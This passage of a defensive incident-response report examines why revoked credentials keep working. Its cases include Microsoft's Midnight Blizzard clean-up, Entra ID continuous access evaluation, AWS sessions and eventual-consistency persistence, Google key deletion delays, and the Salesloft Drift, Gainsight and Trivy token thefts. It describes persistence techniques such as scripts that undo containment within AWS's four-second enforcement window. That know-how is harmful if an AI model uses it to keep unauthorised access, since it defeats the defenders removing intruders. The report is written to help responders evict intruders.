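Microsoft, CISA and Robbins do not identify any malicious application that survived the clean-up. The claim that Microsoft could not find all the malicious applications seems to combine its warning that applications can outlast the account an intruder started with and its later announcement that the group was back in its systems. But the warning was about the technique in general, and Microsoft said the group used stolen information to get back in.

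Press coverage in March may have encouraged the claim. Bajak, writing for the Associated Press, reported that Microsoft was "still trying to evict" the group, and that the hackers clearly had a foothold by the time Microsoft removed them from the email accounts. Microsoft's post and filing don't use the word "evict", though it is a fair word to use given an ongoing attack on internal systems. Bajak did not mention a surviving application either.

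Microsoft also had a fairly good way to look for malicious applications. They could read mail because each held a particular Exchange role, and an administrator can list every application that holds it. The list reflects current permissions, so it would be complete even if the logs were not. The intrusion had lasted only about seven weeks, so if Microsoft kept its audit logs for even 90 days, its investigators could have gone back to the group's first sign-in.

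That search could still have missed other kinds of access. If the group had full control of the corporate tenant, it could have added a secret to a legitimate application or given a new application a permission unrelated to mail. The list of applications with the mailbox role would not show either change, and an unused secret would leave no sign-ins to investigate. So the claim lacks evidence, but Microsoft's public statements are not detailed enough to disprove it.

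Those statements warrant caution. Bajak quoted Amit Yoran, then head of the security company Tenable, who accused Microsoft of misleading statements about its breaches. Microsoft also did not correct its inaccurate account of the Storm-0558 key theft until four days after the announcement about stolen secrets. Even so, its explanation for Midnight Blizzard's return was embarrassing, because it meant that employees had kept valid credentials in their mail. A company trying to make the incident look smaller would probably not have chosen that explanation.

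Microsoft did not say in its January or March statements that it had completely removed the group. It came closest in its January filing, where it claimed to have removed the group's access to email accounts. Summaries of its later security progress reports include the number of applications and tenants it has removed, but no statement that the group is gone.

### Removing unused applications and tenants

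Microsoft started the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023 and accelerated it because of the intrusion. In May 2024, Microsoft (2024) reported that while responding to the attack it had removed more than 1.7 million "Entra ID systems" connected with unused, aged or legacy configurations. The term "Entra ID systems" is too vague for this figure to be compared with the later ones, which count tenants and applications separately.

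Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants as removed. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) raised the tenant total to 6.3 million, including 550,000 removed since September. The November 2025 report added 560,000 tenants and 83,000 applications, according to Microsoft's summary. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gave a total of 1.4 million unused applications without stating the period. The two earlier application figures total only 813,000, so Microsoft either removed nearly 600,000 applications that those figures do not include or changed how it counts.

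These removals reduce the number of places where the next intruder could start. Such a programme should find an old test tenant with no second factor, and Microsoft now sets strict lifetimes for new test tenants. However, removing unused applications does not evict an intruder whose applications are active. The malicious applications of January 2024 were reading mail, so a search for applications without recent activity would have missed them.

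Two other measures relate more directly to what went wrong. Microsoft has been separating credentials so that one from a test tenant can't be used in the corporate tenant, and it reported 98.7 percent isolation in July 2026, up from about 94 percent in April 2025. It did not publish the total number of credentials, but if there were 100,000, the remaining 1.3 percent would be 1,300, and Midnight Blizzard may have needed only one. Microsoft has also been moving applications to narrower permissions, and its programme to reduce highly privileged applications was 78 percent complete by November 2025.

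Responders also need to know who owns each application, so they can ask that owner whether a strange secret or permission is legitimate. By September 2024 Microsoft had entered 23,000 applications in the inventory it uses for emergencies and was still adding more. In that report, the company said that in many cases it will never reach 100 percent compliance with its own standards, because the amount of work changes along the way.

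Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft is assessing its own work here, and Practical 365's *Practical Protection* cautions that outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether the programme is succeeding.

Midnight Blizzard is known to have got back in using secrets found in email. By September 2024, Microsoft had also turned on controls in its office systems that block employees from sharing passwords and keys or restrict access to them. These controls should leave fewer secrets for an intruder to find in a stolen mailbox, but any secret in the mail that Midnight Blizzard copied still works until its owner replaces it.

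## Testing what survives a revocation, 2021 to 2025

When an organisation revokes a stolen credential, the intruder may still be able to use it for a while. From 2021, researchers at several security companies tested how long access lasts after defenders disable an account, reset a password or delete a key. Access lasted seconds in some cases and could last a year in others. Providers have fixed a few causes, but most are part of how the systems work.

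### Why disabling an account may not end its access

Microsoft's cloud services usually check an access token without contacting the identity provider. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, explains that the service verifies the token's signature and then reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself. Disabling the user's account does not change the token, so the service keeps accepting it. Revoking the user's refresh tokens stops the intruder from getting new access tokens, but one the intruder already holds can work for up to 90 more minutes.

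Services could instead check every token they receive with the identity provider. A standard for this exists, but Microsoft does not use it because it considers an extra query for each request too much overhead. The OAuth revocation standard of 2013 would not help with these tokens either, because the service would not be notified of the revocation. Another proposal was to publish a list of revoked tokens for services to check periodically, but the draft expired. Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes, but according to its *Continuous access evaluation*, these made its products less reliable "without eliminating risks".

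A second kind of delay arises inside the provider. Large cloud providers keep copies of account records on many servers, and a change takes time to reach all of them. Engineers call this eventual consistency. Until the change reaches every server, some may still accept a deleted key that others reject.

Waiting does not help if the credential does not depend on what the defender changed, as with the application secrets in the SolarWinds intrusions. In 2021 researchers showed that certificates can remain valid after a password reset for the same reason.

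### Certificates that outlive a password

Many companies use Microsoft's Active Directory Certificate Services to issue digital certificates on their own networks. A certificate ties a user's identity to a pair of cryptographic keys, and some certificates let the user sign in without a password. In *Certified Pre-Owned*, Schroeder and Christensen (2021) found that an intruder in an ordinary user's account could obtain such a certificate in that user's name without administrator rights. The intruder could then sign in as the user for as long as the certificate was valid, even after the user reset the password. Certificates for computer accounts also kept working after a password reset.

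Pentestlab, a blog about security testing, gives one year as the typical validity period for a certificate. If an intruder obtains a certificate in March and the company resets the user's password in April, the certificate could work for another eleven months. A second password reset, as is done with krbtgt, would not shorten that.

The company has to revoke the certificate itself on the server that issued it. Responders can search that server's records for certificates issued in the user's name since the intrusion began. Other machines check a list of revoked certificates that the server publishes periodically, so this revocation can also take time to work. Disabling the account also blocks sign-ins with the certificate, but an employee usually needs the account back.

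Certificates are meant to work independently of passwords, so Microsoft had no flaw to fix here. It did patch a related flaw, which Oliver Lyak discovered in 2022, that let an attacker gain higher privileges through the certificate system. *Certificates and Pwnage and Patches, Oh My!* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2022) followed up on those patches. A company that installs the patches still has to look for certificates that an intruder obtained through the normal process.

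### AWS sessions that outlive their key

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lets a program exchange a long-lived access key for temporary credentials that work for one session. Amazon recommends temporary credentials because stolen ones soon expire. But CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* reported in 2023 that intruders were using stolen long-lived keys to create their own sessions, which continued after responders deactivated the keys.

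Such a session lasts 12 hours by default and 36 hours at most. *Account Manipulation*, an entry in AWS's catalogue of attack techniques, gives the same figures and confirms that the credentials remain valid after someone deactivates the original key. If an intruder starts a 36-hour session at 09:00 on Monday and responders deactivate the key at 10:00, the session can run until 21:00 on Tuesday.

In a test account, CrowdStrike created a session from a user's key, disabled the key and found that the session still worked. If the user had permission to manage keys, the session could also re-enable the key, which could then be used to create new sessions.

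AWS had correctly documented that these sessions could not change users or permissions through its command-line tools or programming interface. The restriction did not apply to the web console, and responders could easily miss the difference. AWS added an explicit statement about the console after CrowdStrike raised the problem. CrowdStrike did not report any change to the sessions themselves.

The remedy works because AWS applies changes in the user's permissions to existing sessions, so responders can remove a session's permissions without ending it. CrowdStrike recommended attaching a policy that denies the user every action, since a denial overrides any permission. The existing permissions stay on record, so investigators can still see what the intruder was able to do. Sessions created by an account's root user, which has full access to the account, last at most an hour. Responders can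 cut one off sooner only through a policy set by the organisation the account belongs to, so they can't do this for an account outside any organisation.

Staff and programs often instead use roles, which are sets of permissions that they take on for a session. Denying all requests from a role would block everyone who uses it, so AWS lets an administrator attach a policy that denies requests only from sessions issued before a chosen time. Legitimate users can then start new sessions, but so can the intruder unless responders first remove whatever let the intruder use the role.

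The security company Red Canary warns that after an administrator signs a user out of AWS's central sign-in service, role sessions the user has already started can continue for up to 12 hours. It too recommends policies that deny access.

### The four-second delay at AWS

These policies also take effect after a short delay. In 2025, Agavriloae reported research from the security company OFFENSAI in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*. AWS showed changes to keys and permissions immediately but took about four seconds to enforce them, so a deleted key still worked during that time.

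Four seconds is too short for most people to do anything useful, but an intruder with administrator rights could run a script that watched for new restrictions and reversed them before AWS enforced them. The restrictions an intruder could remove this way included the policy that CrowdStrike had recommended attaching to a compromised user.

AWS has fixed one case, so a deleted key can no longer be used to create a new one, but Agavriloae wrote that the other cases remained. He advised responders to start with an organisation-wide policy, which the compromised account has no authority to change, and only then delete keys and revoke sessions. This prevents the intruder from undoing the work while it is in progress, as does freezing a loop from an account the intruder can't reach.

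Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* (2026) describes an independent test of this advice against an automated adversary. The organisation-level policy worked, but none of the standard AWS containment steps did. Sonrai benefits from this result because it sells a product that relies on such policies, but its explanation is sound. The policies do not protect standalone AWS accounts or an organisation's management account. An intruder who controls the management account could do far more than exploit a four-second delay.

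### Hidden applications and deleted keys at Google

Google users have a single page where they can review and remove applications that have access to their accounts. Astrix Security's *GhostToken* described a flaw that let a malicious application disappear from that page without losing its access. Google hid applications that were awaiting deletion, but the permissions users had given them still existed. Users could not revoke those permissions because the page no longer listed the applications.

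According to SecurityWeek, a hidden application could have let an attacker read the victim's email and files and track their location. SecurityInformed reports that Astrix discovered the flaw in June 2022, and Google released a patch on 7 April 2023, according to Cyber Security News. Users can now find such an application on the page and remove it. Google also lets a company's administrators list the outside applications that staff have used, see which kinds of data each one can reach, and restrict that access.

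Google's API keys disappeared from the console when deleted but continued to work for several minutes. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured the delay for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials over two days, he created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys worked for between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Google told users in its deletion message that the key could no longer make requests.

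One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. Even at 5 percent, an intruder would need only about 20 attempts on average for one success, which would take around five seconds at the rate Leon used.

Leon found that other Google credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. A newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI service, took about a minute, and service account keys took about five seconds. He therefore argued that the longer delay was avoidable. Google first closed his report without planning a fix, then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a highest-priority bug. Leon advised responders to assume that deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch for use of the key during that time.

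### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's main answer to the delay is continuous access evaluation, which it made generally available in January 2022. Entra ID sends a message to participating services when a user's password changes, when Microsoft's risk detection finds that the user is at high risk, or when an administrator disables or deletes the account, revokes its refresh tokens or turns on multifactor authentication. When a service receives a token, it checks for these messages and can reject the token before it expires. Services can also enforce rules about network location without waiting for a message.

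Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but says messages can take up to 15 minutes to work. ERNW tested four services and measured each event three times. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Location rules took effect immediately in every test. ERNW acknowledges that three measurements are too few for reliable averages, but the results are consistent with Microsoft's limit.

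Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW obtained tokens it could inspect for 740 Microsoft services and found support for continuous evaluation in 33 of them, or about 4.5 percent. The 33 include mail, files and Teams, which hold much of the data intruders want. ERNW found no support in Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets, or in Azure Resource Manager, which controls an organisation's cloud resources. Without continuous evaluation, Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, may take up to an hour to detect that someone has deleted an account, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*.

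A service that supports continuous evaluation cannot require it, because the program requesting a token determines whether the token is subject to it. ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs regularly request ordinary tokens. Administrators can check the sign-in logs for the kind of token each sign-in used. ERNW also recommends tying refresh tokens to a device so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

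Microsoft itself lists several exceptions. Continuous evaluation does not support guest accounts. A change to a user's group membership can take up to a day to take effect, so an administrator who needs it sooner has to revoke the user's sessions. People editing a document together may keep their access until they close it. ERNW added that removing an administrator role is not among the listed events, but did not test whether services detect such a change before the token expires.

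These gaps matter more because some access tokens, which normally last an hour, can last up to 28 hours under continuous evaluation. Entra Diff's *What changed on this day* (2025), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, gives the range as 20 to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events now end access when necessary. ERNW's results support this only where a service receives and acts on the event. Only seven of the 33 services issued the longer-lived tokens, and administrators can restore the usual lifetime by setting how often users must sign in.

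Continuous evaluation builds on a standard from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for sign-in. In 2025, the foundation finalised its Shared Signals specifications, which define how one organisation's system can send security events to another's. One of them covers events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. A common format should make it easier for services from different companies to act on each other's revocations, but each company still has to adopt it, and Microsoft has no public interface that lets outside services join its continuous evaluation.

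### An account disabled at noon

Suppose a company disables a user's account at 12:00. An intruder holds a one-hour access token that Entra ID issued to the user at 11:55, and a refresh token that still works. The intruder had also added a secret to an application that has its own permission to read mail.

| What the intruder holds | Under ordinary expiry | Under continuous evaluation |
|---|---|---|
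| Access token issued at 11:55 | Works until 12:55 | Stops by about 12:15, and often within a few minutes |
| Refresh token | Gets no new tokens after 12:00 | Gets no new tokens after 12:00 |
| Application secret | Works until someone removes it or it expires | Works until someone removes it or it expires |

The refresh token stops working first because the intruder has to present it to Entra ID, which rejects refresh tokens for disabled accounts. The company should still revoke it in case someone later re-enables the account.

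The access token may stop working before 12:55 even without continuous evaluation. In earlier tests cited by ERNW, Fabian Bader found that Microsoft Graph, an interface to many of Microsoft's services, sometimes rejected ordinary tokens before they expired if he had disabled or deleted the account, but responders can't rely on that. If Entra ID had issued a 28-hour token at 11:55, it would expire at 15:55 the next day. A service that acts on the message about the disabled account would reject the token long before then, but one that missed the message could accept it for more than a day.

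The application secret keeps working, as in the mail archiver example. If it is valid for a year and nobody finds it, the intruder can keep getting new access tokens for the rest of that year. If responders find and remove it at 15:00, an ordinary one-hour token issued to the application at 14:59 could still work until 15:59. The user's own access would have ended by 12:55, but the intruder could have kept reading mail for another three hours.

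### How long leaked secrets stay valid

The delay after deletion is usually short compared with the time before anyone deletes the secret. NHI Mgmt Group, which sells courses on managing the credentials that programs use, reports that 91.6 percent of secrets are still valid five days after someone notifies the affected organisation. If owners continued to revoke secrets at that rate, half would still work after about 40 days. In practice, revoking half would probably take longer, since the most attentive owners act first and some never do.

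The group benefits from making the problem look serious, and the percentage depends heavily on which secrets are included. For example, an owner may reasonably ignore a key that protects nothing. It would be more useful to sort secrets by what they give access to and track each one until it stopped working.

Counts of exposed keys are easier to obtain. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on the public internet. Another company, Quokka, found more than 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps. Both companies sell security products, and neither figure measures how long a key remained valid after it leaked.

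It is hard even to decide when one of these keys leaked. Google had told developers that they could safely publish the keys, which mainly identified a project for billing. When someone later turned on Gemini for a project, its existing keys also gave access to Gemini, including uploaded files. A key could therefore be public for years and then become dangerous without anyone changing it or copying it again. Truffle Security advised owners to replace their oldest keys first, and Google said it had begun to block attempts to use Gemini with leaked keys.

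Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". The word "dying" allows for delays like Google's, where even the fastest deletion in Leon's trials took nearly eight minutes. The sixty seconds start only when someone finds the key, so the standard would not shorten the time an undiscovered key stays usable.

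## Third-party tokens and rotation under observation, 2025 to 2026

Companies often give an outside supplier's software an OAuth token to work with their data. The supplier then holds tokens for all its customers, and an intruder who breaks into the supplier can take them all at once. This happened in August 2025 to Salesloft, a maker of sales software. Its product Drift runs chatbots on corporate websites and connects to Salesforce, where companies keep customer and support-case records.

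The break-in had started months earlier. *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* (2025), a summary of Mandiant's findings by Thailand's computer security agency, ThaiCERT, dates the compromise of Salesloft's GitHub account to between March and June. The intruders downloaded private code, added guest users and set up automated workflows. They then moved into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

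### What the Drift tokens opened

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the theft, and revised it two days later.

| Date in August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Earliest known theft of Salesforce data with Drift tokens |
| 9 | The intruder reads mail in a few Google Workspace accounts with tokens from another Drift integration |
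| 18 | Last known theft of Salesforce data |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active Drift access and refresh tokens |
| 26 | Google describes the theft and tells customers to search for exposed secrets |
| 28 | Google tells customers to distrust every token stored in or connected to Drift |

Google said hundreds of Salesforce instances (each one organisation's own copy of the service) were affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025). A later report puts the number at about 760.

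The mass revocation on 20 August took effect for every Salesforce customer at once, including those who did not know they were victims. Microsoft had done something similar in 2023 when it blocked its stolen signing key. But the August revocation came 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last known theft, so it mostly prevented further use of the tokens.

Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to re-authenticate the connection between Drift and Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention stolen tokens. Customers who followed it had no particular reason to look for stolen data until Google's warning six days later. That delay mattered because the intruder was searching the copied records for more credentials, such as passwords, Amazon cloud keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to find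 them because customers sometimes paste keys into requests for help.

Google's first advice covered only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, because Salesloft had indicated that the others were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects Drift to mail accounts. The intruder had used those tokens 19 days earlier, on 9 August. Because a second kind of token had been stolen, it was no longer safe to assume that the theft was limited to one integration. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.

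Larsen and colleagues told customers to list every outside service connected to their copy of Drift, replace the credentials for each connection and check each service's logs for the intruder's known network addresses. Customers also had to search Salesforce for cloud key identifiers, words such as "password" and "secret", and the addresses of their own sign-in pages. The intruder had deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, and customers could ask Salesforce for the exact queries the intruder had run to narrow down which records to read.

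A search for the word "password" misses passwords sent in messages that don't contain that word, such as "try this" followed by the password. Google also recommended scanning programs that recognise secrets by their format, which helps more with cloud keys than with passwords people made up.

### Tokens from 2017 at Gainsight

On 19 November 2025, Salesforce noticed requests that used tokens issued to Gainsight, another supplier, but came from outside Gainsight's systems. Salesforce revoked all active tokens for the integration. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected instances.

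Press reports soon linked the incident to Drift. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* repeats a ShinyHunters member's claim to the news site BleepingComputer that the group had broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Salesloft theft. The claim is plausible because Gainsight confirmed that it was one of the affected Drift customers. The figure of 760 instances also comes from TechRadar.

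The tokens do not fit the claim well. In Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, technology chief Prem Parameswaran describes a file of 285 tokens that someone claiming to be the intruder sent to Mandiant on 20 November. Customers had issued the oldest in October 2017 and the newest in August 2023. An intruder who got into Gainsight with Drift's secrets in late 2025 and copied its current tokens should have obtained some newer ones. Gainsight did not find the set in its current systems or backups. Its logs went back one year, far enough to cover the Drift theft, and Mandiant found nothing in them to explain how the tokens got out.

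The tokens' age shows when somebody compiled the list, so it does not fully rule out a recent breach, although Parameswaran concluded that it did. An old file of tokens could have sat on a laptop or in a support case for two years before an intruder copied it. Gainsight acknowledges that the tokens may have come from outside its systems. The Drift thieves could have found such a file in the Salesforce data they took, but this is unproven. The only published support is the group's own claim, and Mandiant could not identify the source.

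Whoever held the tokens tested about 250 of them on 22 October and used the working ones from 16 to 19 November. By late November, only about 66 tokens (23 percent of the set) still existed in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the rest over the years. That is far fewer than Google's count of more than 200 potentially affected instances. Google may have counted every instance that could have been exposed, or some old tokens may have disappeared from Gainsight's records but still worked at Salesforce. A supplier can replace its own copy of a token without anyone revoking the old one at the service that issued it.

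In response, Gainsight set its tokens to refresh every few hours, made each refresh token work only once, and restricted the network addresses from which the tokens can be used. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* adds that the company replaced all its credentials for Amazon storage, Snowflake and Salesforce, and that Mandiant verified the work. With the new token settings, a list of tokens compiled in August 2023 would have been useless within days. The old tokens worked until someone revoked or replaced them, so the one from 2017 could have worked for eight years.

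### Trivy in February and March 2026

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws. Developers commonly run it in pipelines, the automated steps that build and test their software, many of them on GitHub. Aqua also used a GitHub pipeline to build Trivy. Pipelines need secrets for tasks such as publishing a release, so an intruder who controls a pipeline can often read its secrets.

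In late February 2026, intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and took a privileged access token. The token belonged to aqua-bot, Aqua's automation account, according to *20 Days Later*, an investigation for Boost Security (Proulx, 2026). At least 33 automated workflows across Aqua's projects relied on it. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials.

On 19 March, 18 days later, the intruder used aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The intruder also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two ready-made pipeline steps that other developers use to run Trivy. Each version of a step has a tag, a label that points to specific code. Someone with enough access can point the tag to different code, and every pipeline that refers to the tag will run that code next time. The altered code stole secrets from the pipeline and then ran the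 normal scan, so the results looked right. More than 10,000 workflows referred to trivy-action, according to Proulx.

Aqua put its containment of the attack at about 20:38 UTC that evening, but GitHub's security advisory on the incident, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), shows that the altered trivy-action tags remained until about 05:40 the next morning, 12 hours after the attack began. The malicious release stayed available for about three hours and the altered setup-trivy for about four.

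On 22 March, two more malicious versions of Trivy appeared on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software, and stayed there for about ten hours. That evening, somebody made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a post the company updated until 1 April, treats both events as confirmation that the intruder had regained access after the first containment.

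### What Aqua confirmed about the rotation

Aqua gave two explanations for the intruder's return on 19 March. In the advisory, it wrote that the rotation "was not atomic". An atomic change takes effect all at once or not at all. Aqua had replaced its credentials over a few days, so the intruder could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as Aqua created them. In its blog post, Aqua wrote instead that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and had left the intruder with credentials that still worked.

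Under the first explanation, Aqua may have replaced every secret but lost some of the replacements to the intruders, which better timing would fix. Under the second, it overlooked some of the old secrets, as Cloudflare had done in 2023, and needed a better inventory. Both may have happened.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An intruder took a privileged token in late February | Aqua's finding, which Proulx's investigation supports |
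| Aqua replaced its credentials over a few days | Aqua's own statement |
| Aqua had replaced aqua-bot's main token by 1 March | Proulx's inference from failed automated runs |
| Some old credentials still worked afterwards | Aqua's finding, without a list of the credentials |
| The intruder read new secrets during the rotation | Aqua's inference, which it worded as a possibility |
| The intruder had regained access by 22 March | Aqua's finding, from the Docker Hub images and exposed repositories |

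The third row reflects a correction to Proulx's first report, which said that Aqua had never replaced the aqua-bot token. Another researcher, Adnan Khan, then noticed that a scheduled job depending on the token had failed six times in a row from 28 February and succeeded again on 1 March. Someone had evidently changed the token and taken a day or so to give the new one to that job. If so, the intruder who controlled aqua-bot on 19 March had either the new token or another way into the account. That is consistent with Aqua's theory about new secrets, but equally consistent with an overlooked second credential. On 20 March Proulx still considered it an open question how the intruder had regained access.

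Microsoft (2026) described the cause only as access from an earlier incident that was "not fully remediated". Robert (2026), a blogger who followed the case, complained that Aqua had not said how many credentials it had missed or why. Without those details, nobody outside Aqua can tell which explanation matters more.

The return on 22 March may have a different cause. According to the GitHub advisory, the intruder published the Docker Hub versions with "separately-compromised" Docker Hub credentials. The malicious build of 19 March had access to Aqua's Docker Hub credentials, so the intruder could have taken them then, but Aqua had not confirmed this. Making internal GitHub repositories public required access to GitHub, which Docker Hub credentials don't give, so the intruder probably held at least two kinds of working credential three days after Aqua thought it had contained the attack.

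The same build exposed the key Aqua uses to sign some of its Linux packages. Proulx found that Aqua had used this key since 2019 and had not replaced it by the time he wrote. A thief could use it to sign a malicious package as Aqua, but not to get into Aqua's systems.

### The number of altered tags

Published accounts differ on how many trivy-action tags were altered. The advisory and Microsoft give 76 out of 77, while Proulx, citing the security company Socket, gives 75 out of 76. Aqua Security used 76 in its own timeline and 75 in a passage based on Socket's analysis.

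In both counts, 0.35.0 is the only tag that escaped, so the difference of one comes from the total number of tags. No source explains the extra tag. Aqua's 76 is probably the better figure because the company could check its own audit log, while Socket was counting from outside. The difference has no practical effect, since anyone who used a tag other than 0.35.0 during those 12 hours had to assume the code was malicious. According to both the advisory and Microsoft, the intruder altered all seven setup-trivy tags.

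### Replacing three secrets in the wrong order

Rotating secrets gradually can let an intruder steal the replacements. Suppose an intruder has copied three secrets, A, B and C, and A can be used to read the place where responders store the replacements for B and C. A might be the token for an automation account, and B and C might be passwords for publishing sites. If the responders replace B first, then C, and leave A until last because the most programs depend on it, the intruder can use A to read the new B and C.

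| Step | Working secrets the intruder holds |
|---|---|
| Before the rotation | Old A, old B, old C |
| Responders replace B | Old A, new B, old C |
| Responders replace C | Old A, new B, new C |
| Responders replace A | New B, new C |

The responders have now replaced every secret on their list, but the intruder still has two that work. A later check for old credentials would find nothing wrong. Repeating the rotation in the same order would remove the intruder's access if they held only B and C, but it would fail in the same way if they had found another route to A in the meantime.

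Replacing A first works here because the intruder can't read the new B or the new C once the old A has stopped working. But if B can also read the replacement for A, the delegation graph has a loop, so responders have to disable A and B together before storing a new version of either.

Revoking every secret at once breaks the loop, even if responders don't know which secrets give access to which others. But the secrets belong to several services, and some services take minutes to enforce a revocation, as Google did with API keys in Leon's tests. Responders therefore have to wait until every old secret has stopped working before they store any replacements, which makes the outage longer.

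Suppose one team replaces secrets A, B and C in turn, taking 20 minutes for each to create the replacement and give it to the programs that need it. Once revoked, A takes 30 minutes to stop working everywhere, while B and C stop working immediately. The outage below is the time that programs spend without a working secret, added up across all three secrets.

| Method | Outage | What the intruder can still use |
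|---|---|---|
| Replace B, then C, then A | 60 minutes | New B and new C, indefinitely |
| Replace A, wait until old A stops, then replace B and C | 60 minutes | Old A and old B for 30 minutes, old C for 50 |
| Revoke all three, wait until old A stops, then replace B and C | 140 minutes | Old A for 30 minutes |

Starting with A adds only a 10-minute wait compared with the order that fails. It is the best choice when the responders are sure there is no loop and the intruder can do little harm with B and C in 50 minutes. An intruder who could use C to publish malicious software would need less time than that. Revoking all three adds 80 minutes of outage but leaves the intruder with only old A, and there is nothing new to read with it during that half-hour.

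Both safe methods depend on the responders knowing about every secret. If a fourth secret, D, can also read the store and nobody has listed it, the intruder can use D to collect all the replacements. A third approach is to build a separate clean system, create the new secrets there and move the work across. D has no access to the new system unless someone copies it over, so leaving a secret off the list does less damage. The outage can be as short as the switch. However, the intruder keeps the old access while the responders build the new system, which could take weeks. CISA's eviction procedure avoided this by taking the network offline first, which meant several days without internet access.

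Moving to a clean system also doesn't invalidate credentials for outside services. If C is a Docker Hub password, Docker Hub will accept it until someone changes it there, no matter where the new pipeline runs.

Aqua builds its commercial product outside GitHub, with separate pipelines and secrets, which may have protected it. The company reported no sign that the intruder had reached the product, but Robert notes that Aqua has not published an outside audit to confirm this. For its open-source projects, Aqua eventually locked down all automation, service accounts and tokens together, which was closer to revoking everything at once than its response in early March.

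### The cost in outages

The first rotation at Trivy was gradual and caused little disruption. The only job whose failures are public missed six runs in about a day and a half. Organisations presumably choose gradual rotation because it keeps most things working.

In the later clean-up, Aqua removed every version of setup-trivy except a new clean one, and other people's pipelines failed if they used the deleted versions. Aqua also deleted the altered trivy-action tags but could not re-create them under the same names. GitHub can lock a release so that nobody can change it, and it treated the tags as locked after the intruder moved them. Aqua had to publish the original code under new names that began with "v", and users of the old versions had to edit their pipelines. Aqua had still not restored three of the versions when it revised the advisory on 30 March. According to the advisory, the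 same locking feature had protected tag 0.35.0 from the intruder.

Users also had to replace any secret that an affected pipeline could read, and not all could do so in time. Microsoft reported that the campaign spread within days to two other developer tools, Checkmarx's KICS and LiteLLM, and in April to the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. Aqua had found that the intruders were using stolen publishing tokens to spread malicious code. Every user who ran the altered step could therefore face the same ordering problem as Aqua.

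At Salesloft and Gainsight, mass revocation stopped the product from working with Salesforce for all customers, including those whose data the intruder had not touched. Gainsight's *Supporting Our Customers and Community*, a message from its chief executive, described how the company was helping customers keep working while disconnected. Salesforce later restored the connection, as FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, a notice from the US brokerage industry's regulator, confirms. The customers did not choose this outage and most could not have prevented it, but if each had decided for itself whether to revoke, some would have left a stolen token working.

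### Intrusions that began with an earlier one

Mandiant's yearly report *M-Trends 2026* (2026) lists "prior compromise" as the third most common way that intruders got into the organisations Mandiant helped in 2025. SecurityWeek gives its share as 10 percent, up from 8 percent in 2024. The percentage covers only investigations in which Mandiant could identify the way in.

Mandiant describes its evidence as more than 500,000 hours of work. Its breakdown by industry suggests a total of 412 investigations, because every percentage then corresponds to a whole number of cases. If so, 10 percent is at most about 41 cases, and fewer if Mandiant could not identify how the intruders got in for many of them. An increase of two percentage points would be around eight cases, which could easily be chance.

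The share is much higher for ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives 30 percent for ransomware-related incidents, nearly double the previous year's figure according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Ransomware made up 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations, or about 54 cases if the estimate of 412 investigations is right, so the 30 percent represents at most 16 cases.

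Mandiant counts a case as prior compromise when one group gets in through a foothold that a separate group established, so these figures don't measure the share of intrusions that followed a failed clean-up. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then sell or hand over the access. In 2025 the median time from the first break-in to the handover was 22 seconds, according to SecurityWeek. In at least half of the handovers Mandiant timed, therefore, defenders had no chance to try to remove the first group before the second arrived.

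Because the definition requires a different group, it also leaves out the cases that matter most for eradication, where the same group comes back through access it kept, as Midnight Blizzard did at Microsoft. Some of Mandiant's cases probably followed an incomplete clean-up, but the published percentages don't separate them.

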